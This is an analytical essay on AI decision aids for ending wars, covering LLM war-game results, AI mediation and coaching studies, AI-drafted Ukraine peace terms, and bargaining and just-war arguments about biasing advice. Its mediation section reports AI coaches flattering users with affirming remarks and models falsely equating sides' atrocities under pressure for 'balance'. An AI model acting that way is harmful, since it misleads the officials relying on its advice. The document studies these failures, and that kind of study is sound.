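*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tests bargaining most directly, using a war game in which 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches. In each match, two models collect resources on a small grid and try to destroy each other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. Neither can see the whole board or the other's uranium stock. A player can also send messages, propose a three-turn ceasefire or a peace that ends the match in a draw, and issue an ultimatum demanding surrender.

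Of the 54 matches, 46 ended in a nuclear strike, four in conquest by tanks, three in surrender and one in peace. The models proposed peace 14 times and a ceasefire 46 times. Their opponents accepted one peace proposal and three ceasefires.

The scoring is enough to explain these refusals without assuming a preference for war. A win scores 3 points, peace scores 1 and a loss scores 0. A player with probability q of winning can expect 3q points from fighting on, so refusing peace gives a higher expected score whenever q > 1/3. For example, a player with an even chance of winning expects 1.5 points from fighting on and only 1 from peace.

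Two players who judged their chances correctly would almost never both want peace. Each would want it only if their chance of winning were below one third. No match ended in mutual destruction or ran out of time, so the two chances add up to about 1 and cannot both be that low. A match fought to the end is worth 3 points in total, while peace is worth only 2. The bargaining model has a bargaining range because war destroys something, but in this game war adds a point to the total, so there is no range.

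The only accepted peace offer seems to have depended on a misjudgement by DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, and would win unless GLM accepted a draw. DeepSeek had 24 units and GLM had 11. GLM did well to accept, since it was probably about to lose. Ricci counts the episode as successful deterrence, but DeepSeek was one unit short of a bomb and gave up a likely win worth 3 points for a draw worth 1. It could not see GLM's stock, so it may have offered the draw to avoid the risk that GLM would launch first.

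The ceasefires were also bad deals. They stopped tanks for three turns but only made the bomb somewhat more expensive to launch, so a player who accepted one gave its rival time to finish a bomb without facing tank attacks. The prompt may also have discouraged peace, because it opened with the two ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to "force a draw".

Surrender was the only deal in the game that could leave both sides better off. A player who accepted an ultimatum got half a point and the winner still got 3, so accepting raised the expected score of any player whose chance of winning was below one sixth. The models accepted three of 59 ultimatums. The 56 refusals would be evidence of stubbornness only if the players who refused had chances below that threshold.

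The refusals of peace would be informative if a win scored 1.5, to reflect a war that had ruined half the prize. Peace would then be better for any player with less than a two-thirds chance of winning, so both sides would gain from it in any fairly even match. Refusals in those matches would be evidence about the model and not just about the scoring.

### What messages between enemies change

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests a simpler choice. In each period, two players simultaneously decide whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The best outcome for a player is to attack a rival who does nothing. The next best is peace, followed by both attacking, and the worst is to do nothing while the rival attacks. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model) each played 20 games under each set of rules.

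| Rules | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Same as the first, with three players | 81.3% |
| Same as the first, but players know there are 10 periods | 100% |

The timing of the wars does not fit well with Chupilkin's conclusion that communication reduces conflict by letting players signal and return each other's restraint. Players could read a message only in the period after the other side sent it, yet 33 of the 34 wars in games with messages began in the first period, before anyone had read one. Without messages, 51 of 52 wars began in that period. Games that were peaceful in the first period nearly always stayed peaceful, with or without messages. The prospect of talking seems to have made the models more willing to wait, while the messages themselves had few wars left to prevent. GPT-5 Mini alone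 accounted for half of the fall in wars.

A known end date had the opposite effect. In the tenth period, a player has no future peace to protect, so it attacks. Both players can foresee this, which removes the reason to hold back in the ninth period, and so on back to the first. Three quarters of these games ended in war immediately. Sonnet kept the peace in every two-player game of unknown length, with or without messages, but all of its games with a known end ended in war. Payne's deadlines had a similar effect on GPT-5.2. A truce with a fixed expiry date gives real governments some of the same reasons to strike early, so an aid's recommendation of such a truce should cover what happens when it expires.

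The players had nothing to divide and no terms to offer, so the game measures trust between rivals rather than skill in reaching a settlement. Evidence about that skill is more limited. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) took 1,000 moments from human games of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and had models write the next message. The models' tactics differed substantially from people's. This does not mean the models negotiate worse, since they could get good terms without copying human players.

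### Mediating between two sides

A mediator has to decide when to speak and what to say. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on both, using invented conversations in which people from different cultures fall out over questions such as what makes a good neighbour. Six models read ten-turn conversations and picked the turn at which a mediator should step in. The right answer was always one of the six turns from the third to the eighth, so a random guess among those turns would be right 16.7% of the time. In the paper's summary, the models' accuracy is below 33%, but the detailed results range from 11.3% to 35.8%. Most of the models picked an early turn whatever the conversation contained.

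This is weaker evidence about diplomacy than it sounds. Most of the models were small, and all were old by late 2026 standards. The "right moment" was the turn at which the researchers had instructed the simulated speakers to start disagreeing. Further training on similar conversations raised the accuracy of three models above 91%, so the skill is easy to teach when all the disagreements are generated in the same way. A mediator in a war has to judge whether a government is ready to change its position, with no correct moment defined in advance.

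In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play an online seller arguing with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, about a basketball jersey. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Talks broke down in 47.3% of the disputes with the AI mediator, 58.0% of those with a human mediator and 54.2% of those with none. These differences could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 50 to 59 disputes. Reliably detecting a true fall from 54% to 47% would require about 800 disputes in each group.

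The AI mediator behaved differently from the human ones, though. It suggested a trade-off, such as a partial refund in exchange for removing a bad review, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The sellers' messages also became less angry, fearful or sad after it spoke. But both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue, which makes finding a trade much easier. Governments at war hide their priorities, because the enemy will demand whatever they admit they could give up.

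A decision aid usually works for one government, so it is more like a coach who prepares one party before the talks. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared an AI coach with professional mediators in this role. Thirty-eight students prepared for an argument with imaginary roommates about chores, guests and noise. Both kinds of coach raised the students' trust and their confidence in a good outcome, and the AI guessed their priorities more accurately. However, 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming remarks, about twice the rate of the human mediators. Students also rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (up 0.20 on a five-point scale) but less important after talking to a person (down 0.36).

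The groups were small, and a dispute over a roommate's guest policy differs from one over a border, but the danger is still worth taking seriously for an aid that advises a minister. If the aid keeps agreeing about how much the territory matters, the minister could put a higher value V into the test pV > C. The aid could then favour fighting on even though its own weights and facts had not changed. Bergen and Kraus cut the share of affirming messages to 16.8% by instructing the model to challenge vague answers and ask how the other side sees things.

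Mediators can also be too even-handed. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested nine versions of models from four developers on 90 conversations about armed conflicts, looking for faults such as denying a genocide or treating documented atrocities as equivalent. The failure rate ranged from 6% for the best version to 47% for the worst. When users pressed for "balance" in cases where international courts had assigned responsibility, five of the nine failed at least 80% of the time. A mediator can treat both sides fairly without pretending that they did the same things. An aid that equated their actions to make a deal easier would be misrepresenting the facts.

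### Drafting terms for Ukraine

In early 2025, CSIS tried using models to draft a peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine. Its researchers gathered the texts of 333 peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen set of documents and passes the relevant parts to the model with each question. The model was looking up the treaties, although a radio report on the project described this as training. The researchers asked the model about common features of past agreements and likely obstacles in Ukraine, then had it write three increasingly ambitious agreements.

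| Draft | Main terms | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Immediate ceasefire, withdrawal of Russian forces | Security guarantees, competing territorial claims, NATO membership, monitoring |
| Moderate | Also a buffer zone, international monitoring, a non-aggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality | Return of all Ukraine's pre-war land |
| Comprehensive | Also Russian recognition of Ukraine's borders, accountability for war crimes and a mutual defence pact between the two countries | NATO membership for Ukraine |

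The minimalist draft is short, but it asks Russia to give up everything its army had taken and offers nothing in return, so Russia would have had no reason to sign. It also omits the monitors and guarantees that Fortna links to lasting ceasefires. More strangely, the comprehensive draft makes Ukraine a military ally of the country that invaded it. This mutual defence pact would leave Ukraine relying for its safety on the government it most fears, though such a pact may be sensible between former enemies who have truly made peace.

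The researchers then asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests. The new draft dropped the defence pact and let Ukraine join NATO later, but also committed it to stay non-aligned, a contradiction that CSIS points out. CSIS warns that without precise instructions a model may default to compromises that suit neither Ukraine nor the United States. The drafts were also vague about how monitoring and verification would work, and much of the hard negotiating is over those details.

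The exercise shows that a model can quickly list issues and suggest several ways to combine them, but it did not test whether either government would accept any of the results. The minimalist draft left out territory and Ukraine's future security, which were still the main obstacles to a settlement by mid-September 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability*. American envoys had visited Moscow and Kyiv earlier that month without announcing a breakthrough on either issue.

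Another project comes closer to testing acceptance. In *Argumentation for Common Ground*, Cavatorta and Rago (2026) ranked 64 possible peace agreements between Israelis and Palestinians, built from eight clauses such as a freeze on settlements or a shared capital in Jerusalem. They scored each clause by how strongly each public favours or opposes it, then combined the scores. The ranking had a correlation of 0.448 with the results of a survey of 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians, where 1 would be a perfect match.

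That is a moderate success, but it was easier to achieve than it looks because the clause scores came from the same survey. The method did worse at predicting which agreements people prefer to the present situation. Survey respondents preferred 56 of the 64 agreements. The method approved 63, and the only one it rejected was among the 56, so approving all 64 would have been slightly more accurate. The survey measure also pooled the two publics, although a peace agreement needs enough support on each side. An agreement with 80% support on one side and 30% on the other would pass with 55%.

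Language models had only a supporting role in this work. In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 searched opinion polls for reasons people gave for or against each clause, and the researchers checked each reason against its source. This left 29 usable arguments from seven reports. Of the 14 Israeli arguments, 12 opposed the proposed changes, while 11 of the 15 Palestinian ones favoured them. For a negotiator, this list may be more useful than the ranking, because it shows the objections a deal has to address.

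### AI in actual peace work

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented use of AI by people working for peace in a current conflict. Between April and July 2024, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace to consult more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Language models helped process what participants wrote, and a ranking method favoured statements with support on both sides. The group produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported.

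Unlike the pooled survey measure, this result required agreement from both sides. But the participants had already chosen to work for peace and could not commit a government or an armed group to anything. The project is good evidence that AI can help willing people find shared wording in the middle of a war, but a minister could not use it to predict what the other side's leaders would sign.

The United Nations mostly uses AI for consultation and staff work. The Innovation Cell in the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) trains officers to use generative AI to analyse conflicts, prepare briefings and synthesise information. It also runs an AI platform on which senior officials can consult up to 1,000 people at once. In May 2026, its members showed such tools to participants from Central Asia and Afghanistan in a session that DPPA says stressed human oversight. The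 UN Development Programme's Crisis Bureau helped evaluate a prototype that drafts situation reports for peacebuilders, described in *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025).

Peace organisations are wary of giving AI more authority than this. CMI, the Finnish foundation started by former president Martti Ahtisaari, accepts in its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* that AI can help mediators analyse complex information, but warns against treating AI output as neutral.

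Governments are freer to use AI for their own side. The Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev uses it to prepare for talks, though the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал noted that he did not say which model he used. If both delegations prepare with AI, each may arrive with better arguments for its own demands, which could make the talks clearer without shortening them. No public record yet shows a government accepting peace terms because an AI proposed them.

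### What a good benchmark would score

The simplest way to score a negotiator is to count the agreements it reaches, but a model that surrendered at once would then get full marks. In the earlier example of two countries, war is worth 0.50 of the disputed territory to A and 0.25 to B. The table shows four possible settlements.

| A's share | Would both prefer it to war? | A's gain over war | B's gain over war |
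|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | No, A would refuse | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| 0.51 | Yes | +0.01 | +0.24 |
| 0.60 | Yes | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| 0.74 | Yes | +0.24 | +0.01 |

A benchmark that counted agreements could not distinguish the last three rows. One that added up the two sides' gains could not distinguish any of the rows, because the sum is always 0.25. A benchmark therefore has to record separately what each side gave up. A model that advises A to take 0.51 when B would have conceded 0.74 has accommodated B far more than it needed to. If it advises A to take 0.45, it is biased toward ending the war in the sense defined earlier. If it advises A to refuse 0.60 when no better offer is coming, it is biased toward fighting on.

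A test of how well a model negotiates peace needs an independent judge of whether the other side would accept a proposal. If another model plays that side, the test measures what models will accept, which may differ from what governments will accept. The designers could fix each side's fallback in advance, hide it from the other side, and have experienced negotiators play some of the games. In a negotiation game about Ukraine designed with GPT's help, Taylor, a retired defence analyst, follows the useful rule that only the player in charge of a government can agree to a concession. Dice then decide uncertain questions, such as whether promised troops arrive.

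That separation also helps test whether terms would hold. The game should continue after the signature, with stray shots, changes of government and chances to rearm. If it stopped at the signature, the benchmark would count the earlier deal that gave A 0.55 of the territory as a success, even though B had no reason to keep that deal once its new army was ready. The wars should also be fictional, so that a model cannot simply repeat what happened in real ones.

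Any such game needs assumptions about how often truces collapse with and without monitors, and the historical evidence for those rates is weak. The designers should run each negotiation under several plausible rates. If a model's terms keep the peace only when monitors prevent nearly every violation, a minister should know that before signing them.

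## Arguments for leaning toward an end to the war

A language model's choices about war change so much with its task that a decision aid would have to be designed to lean steadily toward ending wars. One possible reason to design it that way is that leaders tend to fight on too long, so advice that leans the other way would improve their decisions. Another is that a government that stops too early can sometimes resume fighting, but the deaths caused by continuing are irreversible. There is also a moral argument that, because war does harm, whoever wants to continue one should have to justify it.

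### Leaders who fight on too long

The correction argument holds only if leaders make predictable mistakes about war, those mistakes on balance favour fighting, and an aid can lean the other way by roughly the right amount.

The evidence for the first two comes mostly from psychology. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) listed the biases psychologists had identified in recent decades and found that nearly all of them favour suspicion, aggression or a refusal to concede. If a hawk and a dove both advise a leader who has the usual biases, the leader will find the hawk's arguments more convincing than they deserve.

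Some of these biases distort beliefs. People who start small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, although only about a third succeed. In an experimental wargame, players who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to have overrated themselves, though the effect was statistically significant only for men. People also tend to attribute an enemy's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to its circumstances, so both seem to justify a hard line. They also think less of a proposal because of who made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by their own government lower when the researchers said it came from the Palestinians.

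Other biases affect what people value. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to part with it, while students without one valued it at $3.50. If governments feel losses this much more strongly than gains, a treaty that cuts both sides' arsenals by 10% will look unfair to both. Most people also prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900. The average loss is the same, but the gamble offers a chance of losing nothing, just as fighting on offers a losing government a chance of avoiding defeat.

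Sunk costs are money, effort or lives that have been spent and can't be recovered. The usual advice is to ignore them and compare future costs and benefits, but people often put more into a failing project because they have already put in so much. Kahneman and Renshon report that this tendency seems to be stronger in groups and when the person who made the original decision is still in charge. Both conditions are common in wartime governments.

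A cabinet may not correct its members' errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to the biases tested, including valuing an offer less because it came from an enemy and gambling to avoid losses. Putting one person in charge made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. Kertzer said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the findings suggested group deliberation would be unlikely to restrain Vladimir Putin from riskier military action after a disappointing start in Ukraine. This strengthens the case for help from outside the group, though it also suggests that adding an AI to the discussion may change little.

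The premise that mistakes on balance favour fighting is less secure. The experiments behind the list of biases did not involve conflict, and nobody has measured their combined effect on real decisions about war. Kahneman and Renshon admit that they found no deep reason for the pattern and call it only "intriguing". They also note that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations, and that European politicians in the 1930s would have done better to put more blame on Hitler's character and less on Germany's circumstances.

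Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, thinks that governments at war have generally overestimated their chances and underestimated the costs, but gives an example of the opposite mistake. In February 2022, both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. A decision aid that started from this forecast would already have underestimated Ukraine's chances, and leaning toward ending the war would have made its advice to Kyiv worse.

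### How large a correction

An aid that reports accurate facts will correct some of these mistakes without leaning. For example, Israeli hawks opposed returning the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967, because it would be a great advantage in another war. Kahneman and Renshon think this argument was persuasive partly because people focused on the advantage the land would certainly bring if war came and neglected the chance that returning it would prevent the war. Suppose the chance of war was 30% if Israel kept the Sinai and 10% if it returned it, and Israel's chance of losing such a war was 20% with the Sinai and 40% without it. The overall risk of defeat would then have been 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% with the Sinai and 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% without it. An aid can do this multiplication with λ at zero.

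The bias weight is meant for a different case, in which a leader undercounts the costs of fighting. Suppose the rail junction is again worth 100 and an offensive would really cost 30, but the minister counts only two thirds of that cost and enters 20 into the aid. The chance of success is 25%. An unbiased aid compares the expected gain of 25 with the cost of 20 and recommends the attack, which on average will leave the country 5 units worse off. With λ = 0.5, the aid raises the cost from 20 to 30 and correctly recommends stopping.

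The same aid misleads a minister who already counts the full 30. If the chance of success is 40%, as in the original example, the minister gives up an expected benefit of 10 by following its advice to stop.

In general, a leader who counts a fraction f of the cost needs λ = 1/f − 1, which is 1 for a leader who counts half of it and 0.11 for one who counts 90%. A fixed λ of 0.5 moves leaders closer to the right threshold if they count less than 80% of the cost and further from it if they count more.

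A supplier who sells the same aid to many governments will not know which kind of minister will use it. Suppose half the ministers count two thirds of the cost and the other half count all of it, and that the offensives they consider have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The right threshold for attacking is a 30% chance of success. If the ministers always follow the advice, the results are as follows.

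| Bias weight λ | Threshold if the minister counts two thirds | Threshold if the minister counts everything | Average loss per decision from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 23% | 34.5% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 45% | 0.56 |

So the supplier doesn't need to know the exact size of each minister's error. A small lean helps on average, even though it misleads half of the users. But the lean that is ideal for the careless ministers more than doubles the average loss. If some leaders count the costs of war too heavily, as British and French leaders arguably did in 1938, the best single value would be lower still. No one has the data to choose that value, and coffee-mug prices don't provide it. An aid that also had to offset its own model's tendency to escalate would need a second estimate, and that tendency changes with the wording of the task.

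A constant weight is particularly bad at correcting for sunk costs, because the error they cause grows as the war goes on. Suppose a minister initially values a junction at 100, but adds a tenth of all past losses to that value so that the dead will not have died in vain. An attack with a 25% chance of success has an expected gain of 25, so it isn't worthwhile at a true cost of 30. After losses of 50, the minister values the junction at 105, which makes the expected gain about 26, and still decides against the attack. After losses of 400, the value is 140 and the expected gain is 35, so the minister attacks. It would be better for the aid to record the minister's initial valuation and ask what besides the casualties has changed since.

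A minister might count only two thirds of an operation's cost because of a factual mistake or because of their values. If they expect 2,000 deaths in an operation that will kill 3,000, an accurate forecast will correct the mistake. But a minister who expects 3,000 deaths and is willing to accept them may care less about those lives than we think a leader should, and psychology can't show that this is an error. Kahneman and Renshon point out that even preferring a gamble to a certain loss is compatible with being perfectly rational. Once the aid's forecasts are accurate, much of the remaining case for leaning toward an end to the war is therefore moral.

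### Mistakes that can be undone

According to the argument from unequal errors, even a well-informed government with unbiased leaders will sometimes be wrong, so it should prefer the mistake it can put right. A government that regrets accepting a truce may be able to resume the war, but it cannot bring back soldiers killed in an attack it regrets.

Suppose a government thinks its enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong. An attack would be worth +30 against a weak enemy and −20 against a strong one, so attacking now is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 on average. The government could instead accept a one-month truce, find out which enemy it faces, and attack only if the enemy is weak. If the delay reduces the value of that attack by 10, waiting is worth 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10 on average, twice as much as attacking now. If the enemy uses the month to dig in and the reduction exceeds 20, attacking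 now is better.

The calculation shows that a truce can be worth more than it first appears, but it uses only the government's own weights. An unbiased aid should include the value of keeping the choice open, and it can do so without λ. If its designers cannot estimate this value, they could set a cautious default of recommending that the government stop fighting when the evidence is inconclusive.

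The example also assumes that the government learns something during the truce. It may do so through spies and satellites, but in the bargaining model governments learn each other's strength largely through battle. After a month's truce, the government might be as uncertain as before and face a better-prepared enemy.

A more serious objection is that stopping can also do permanent harm. When Czechoslovakia gave up its borderlands after the Munich agreement of 1938, it lost the fortifications it would have needed to reverse its decision and fight. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 before the American withdrawal was complete, and reversing that would have taken another invasion. A government may also be unable to bargain for lost land later. Kahneman and Renshon write that people quickly come to regard a gain as their own but are slow to accept a loss. If governments behave the same way,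 the new owner of a province will soon fight to keep it, while the old one still wants it back.

In the worst case, ending a war leads to a massacre. Moellendorf (2008), in *Jus ex Bello*, argues that an army that has been protecting civilians may have a good reason to keep fighting if they would be slaughtered once it left. Suppose fighting on will kill 5,000 people, while stopping carries a 10% chance of a massacre of 60,000. Stopping then has the higher expected toll, at 6,000 deaths. An aid that treated stopping as the reversible choice would get this comparison wrong, because deaths that follow a withdrawal are as final as deaths in battle.

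But a government that wants to continue a war can easily predict a massacre if the war ends, and such forecasts are hard to check. When Moellendorf was writing, many people expected Iraq to collapse if American troops left. He pointed to a summer 2007 poll in which between 65% and 70% of Iraqis believed the recent American reinforcement had made security worse. If they were right, American troops were contributing to the disaster they were supposed to prevent.

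If a decision aid favours ending a war because a truce can be reversed, that preference should depend on the terms of the truce. The Korean armistice moved each army back two kilometres and left both able to fight. An agreement that hands over a fortified line or disarms one side makes it impossible to resume the war, so the argument for stopping while in doubt does not apply.

### Whether a just war can become wrong to continue

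Just war theory, an old body of thought about when war is morally permissible, traditionally had principles for starting a war (*jus ad bellum*) and for fighting one (*jus in bello*). In 2008 two philosophers, Moellendorf and Rodin, independently argued that ending a war needed principles too. Moellendorf called these *jus ex bello*, and Rodin called them *jus terminatio* in *Two Emerging Issues of Jus Post Bellum*.

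In Moellendorf's account, a government may continue a war only if it still has a just cause, is reasonably likely to succeed, will not do harm out of proportion to the cause, and has no diplomatic way to achieve the same aim. It must also look for a diplomatic way itself, not wait for the enemy to suggest one. All of these conditions can change during the war. A war that was right to start can become hopeless, and continuing to fight can become the only way to protect people endangered by a war that should never have been started. Seth Lazar objects that the only question throughout is whether fighting is justified. This makes little difference to an adviser, because Lazar also thinks the government must keep asking that question.

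The moral argument for a lean is that war is wrong unless it meets these conditions at every stage, not only on the first day. A government caught up in a war is unlikely to check them often, so on this view the aid should make it justify each further stage of fighting. This supports a default that puts the burden of proof on continuing the war, but not a bias weight, because it doesn't imply that each death should count one and a half times.

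The horror of war can even be a reason for fighting to the end. Statman (2015), in *Ending war short of victory*, observes that if only a very large benefit can justify so much suffering, a government seems to need a clear and lasting victory, and pursuing one leads toward a war of annihilation. Statman thinks the best answer is contractarian, based on rules the parties could be expected to accept. This is harder to apply to an enemy who accepts no rules.

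### What the dead count for

Psychologists worry that past losses lead governments to continue. Philosophers disagree about whether past losses should be a reason to stop.

Rodin (2011), in *Ending War*, imagines a just war whose aims justify at most 1,000 deaths. After 500 people have died with little or no progress, a new estimate puts the further deaths needed for success at 700. The 500 dead cannot be brought back, and 700 is less than 1,000, so it would seem odd to forbid the government to go on. But the total would then be 1,200, so the government would knowingly be fighting a war that kills more people than its aims justify.

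If we value the aims at 1,000 lives, finishing the war leaves a balance of 1,000 − 1,200 = −200, while stopping leaves −500, because 500 people will have died without the aims being achieved. Both totals include those 500 deaths, so they cancel out, which is why the test pV > C has no term for them. In *The war trap*, Rodin (2015) calls a situation like this a sunk-cost dilemma. The government may be permitted to continue a war that is wrong as a whole.

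*Ending Wars* (Moellendorf 2015) raises the strong objection that, if we look only forward, there may be no point at which the killing has to stop. If the next push also fails and the estimate is again 700, the same reasoning approves another push, and then another. Looking only forward would also mean that people who criticised the long war in Afghanistan for its accumulated toll had misunderstood proportionality, which is hard to believe.

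Rodin's remedy is to demand much better evidence for a revised estimate than for the first one. This seems right. If almost nothing has been achieved in the example, nearly the whole task remains, so the generals need to explain why they now expect to lose 700 lives completing it.

Past losses can be evidence that a plan is bad, even if we don't count them as a debt. Suppose that each push takes 700 lives and that success would be worth 1,000. The government is 90% sure that its plan is good, and a good plan has an 80% chance of working, while a bad one has only a 10% chance. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%, so the first push has an expected value of 730 lives and is just worthwhile. If it fails, the government should be only two-thirds sure that the plan is good, and the chance of success falls to about 56.7%. A second push would then be worth about 567 lives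 and take 700, so the government should stop. An honest forecaster will usually reach a stopping point like this after a few failures.

This doesn't fully answer Moellendorf, who also describes a war in which the early losses are no evidence of how many will follow. Its aims are worth 10,000 deaths, it is 90% complete, and 10,000 people have already died because of, say, freak weather. Winning would take another 1,000 deaths. The disagreement about this case is purely moral. Someone who thinks the total matters will want a fixed limit on deaths. A bias weight can't set one, because λ multiplies only the losses still to come.

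### A defender, an aggressor and a stalemate

Suppose the same aid, with λ = 0.5, advises three governments. One has nearly expelled an invader. Another is an aggressor about to complete its conquest. The third is in a stalemate. Each government values victory at 100, and the aid uses the costs that the government's own ministers count.

| Government | Expected gain | Cost | Cost with λ = 0.5 | Unbiased advice | Advice with the lean |
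|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, 80% chance of victory | 80 | 60 | 90 | Continue | Stop |
| Aggressor, 90% chance | 90 | 30 | 45 | Continue | Continue |
| Stalemate, 10% chance | 10 | 9 | 13.5 | Continue | Stop |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from multiplying costs, which has the most effect on a government whose victory would have high costs and the least on one whose victory would have low costs. The aid advises the defender to stop but does not change its advice to the aggressor. Any λ above one third is enough to stop the defender, while λ would have to be above 2 to reverse the advice to the aggressor.

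Moellendorf's principles would normally let the defender continue. It has a just cause and a good chance of success, and there may be no diplomatic way to make the invader leave. The difficulty is whether the war is proportionate. In December 2022 the legal philosopher Reinhard Merkel argued that Ukraine had a duty to negotiate because the war's destruction was becoming too great. Moellendorf (2023), in *"Jus Ex Bello" and the Continued Justice of Ukraine's Fight Against Russia*, replied that proportionality limits the harm a side imposes, not the harm it suffers. If Russian war crimes counted against Ukraine's defence, an invader could make resistance wrong simply by being cruel enough. (What an enemy can gain from such a rule is a problem of its own.)

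The defender's ministers need to know how many of their citizens will die, even though Moellendorf is right about who is to blame. Moellendorf accepts that the position would change if Ukrainians themselves wanted their government to negotiate, and cites a Gallup poll from September 2022 in which 70% wanted to fight until victory. By July 2025, Gallup found that only 24% did, while 69% wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. On Moellendorf's own reasoning this change matters, although wanting talks does not mean accepting whatever terms are offered. A just defender may also be wrong to insist on recovering all of its land. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, thought a prince should give up a rightful claim to one city if recovering it would devastate several others.

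The aggressor should stop, because it has no just cause. It might lose prestige and power if defeated, but Rodin argues that such losses can justify continued fighting only by the side with a just cause. He compares an aggressor to a squatter who has had his post redirected to the house he occupies. The squatter must leave even if he will miss an important letter as a result.

But an aggressor that has created a danger ought to stay and deal with it, just as a squatter who has started a fire ought to put it out before leaving. Rodin believes the United States was wrong to invade Iraq and Afghanistan, and was then obliged to stay for a time to prevent anarchy. Moellendorf similarly wants an unjust war to end as quickly as reasonably possible, while allowing some delay to prevent grave abuses. So an aid that told the aggressor only to stop would leave out much of what the aggressor ought to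 do.

A truce along the present front would let the aggressor keep most of what it has taken. Moellendorf, following Lazar, holds that success in war gives nobody a right to anything. Rodin replies that this principle would make meaningful negotiation impossible, since what each side can demand always depends partly on what it has won. An unjust truce may still be much better than conquest for a defender about to lose everything.

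The case for leaning toward an end to the war is strongest in the stalemate. With a 10% chance of victory, the war probably fails the test of likely success, and the government has good reason to look for a diplomatic way out. But the terms of the settlement still matter. In Korea, the United Nations Command might have ended the war a year earlier by forcing unwilling prisoners to return home. Giving more weight to casualties would favour that bargain regardless of what would happen to the prisoners.

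A single λ therefore does not suit all three governments. Counting harm to the people each government leaves out works better here. Suppose the defender's remaining campaign would do 15 units of harm to people other than its own, the aggressor's would do 100, and that of the side in the stalemate would do 9. With λ at zero, adding this harm to the original losses gives the defender a total of 75 against an expected gain of 80, the aggressor 130 against 90, and the side in the stalemate 18 against 10. The aid now advises the defender to continue and the other two to stop.

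This method also has problems. If the defender had to do 25 units of harm to the invading army, its total would be 85 and the aid would recommend stopping. Just war theorists disagree about whether the lives of soldiers fighting an unjust war should count in full. If a government's weights exclude foreigners, an aid that includes them is still biased toward ending the war in the sense defined earlier. So the government's ministers would have to either agree to the change or not know about it.

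## What an enemy gains from knowing about the bias

The calculations so far have assumed that the enemy's terms don't depend on what the aid recommends. But if an enemy knows that the opposing leader relies on an aid that overweights the cost of war, it has a reason to demand more, because that leader will accept worse terms rather than fight. This is the most serious strategic objection to a bias toward ending wars, and it follows from the bargaining model.

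### Easier agreement on worse terms

In the earlier example, A has a 60% chance of winning the disputed territory, and war costs A 0.10 and B 0.15. Both sides prefer peace if A gets between 0.50 and 0.75. Now suppose A's leader follows an aid with λ = 0.5. The aid counts A's cost as 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, so the least A will accept falls to 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, while the most B will concede stays at 0.75. The bargaining range becomes

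p − (1 + λ)cA < x < p + cB.

The range is now 0.30 wide instead of 0.25, so agreement is easier. But the added part is between 0.45 and 0.50, where fighting would be better for A, judged by A's own weights.

How much B gains depends on who controls the bargaining. If B makes a single final offer, it offers A 0.45 instead of 0.50, so A loses 0.05 (λ × cA). If A makes the final offer, it asks for 0.75 either way and loses nothing. If the two sides meet in the middle of the range, A's share falls from 0.625 to 0.60.

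The extra room is most useful when A is overconfident. In the earlier case, A put its chance of winning at 0.80, B put A's chance at 0.50, and their demands were 0.05 apart. With λ = 0.5, A's minimum falls from 0.70 to 0.65, which just closes the gap. If B's estimate was right, war was worth only 0.40 to A, so A does much better by settling at 0.65. If A's estimate was right, A gives up 0.05 by settling.

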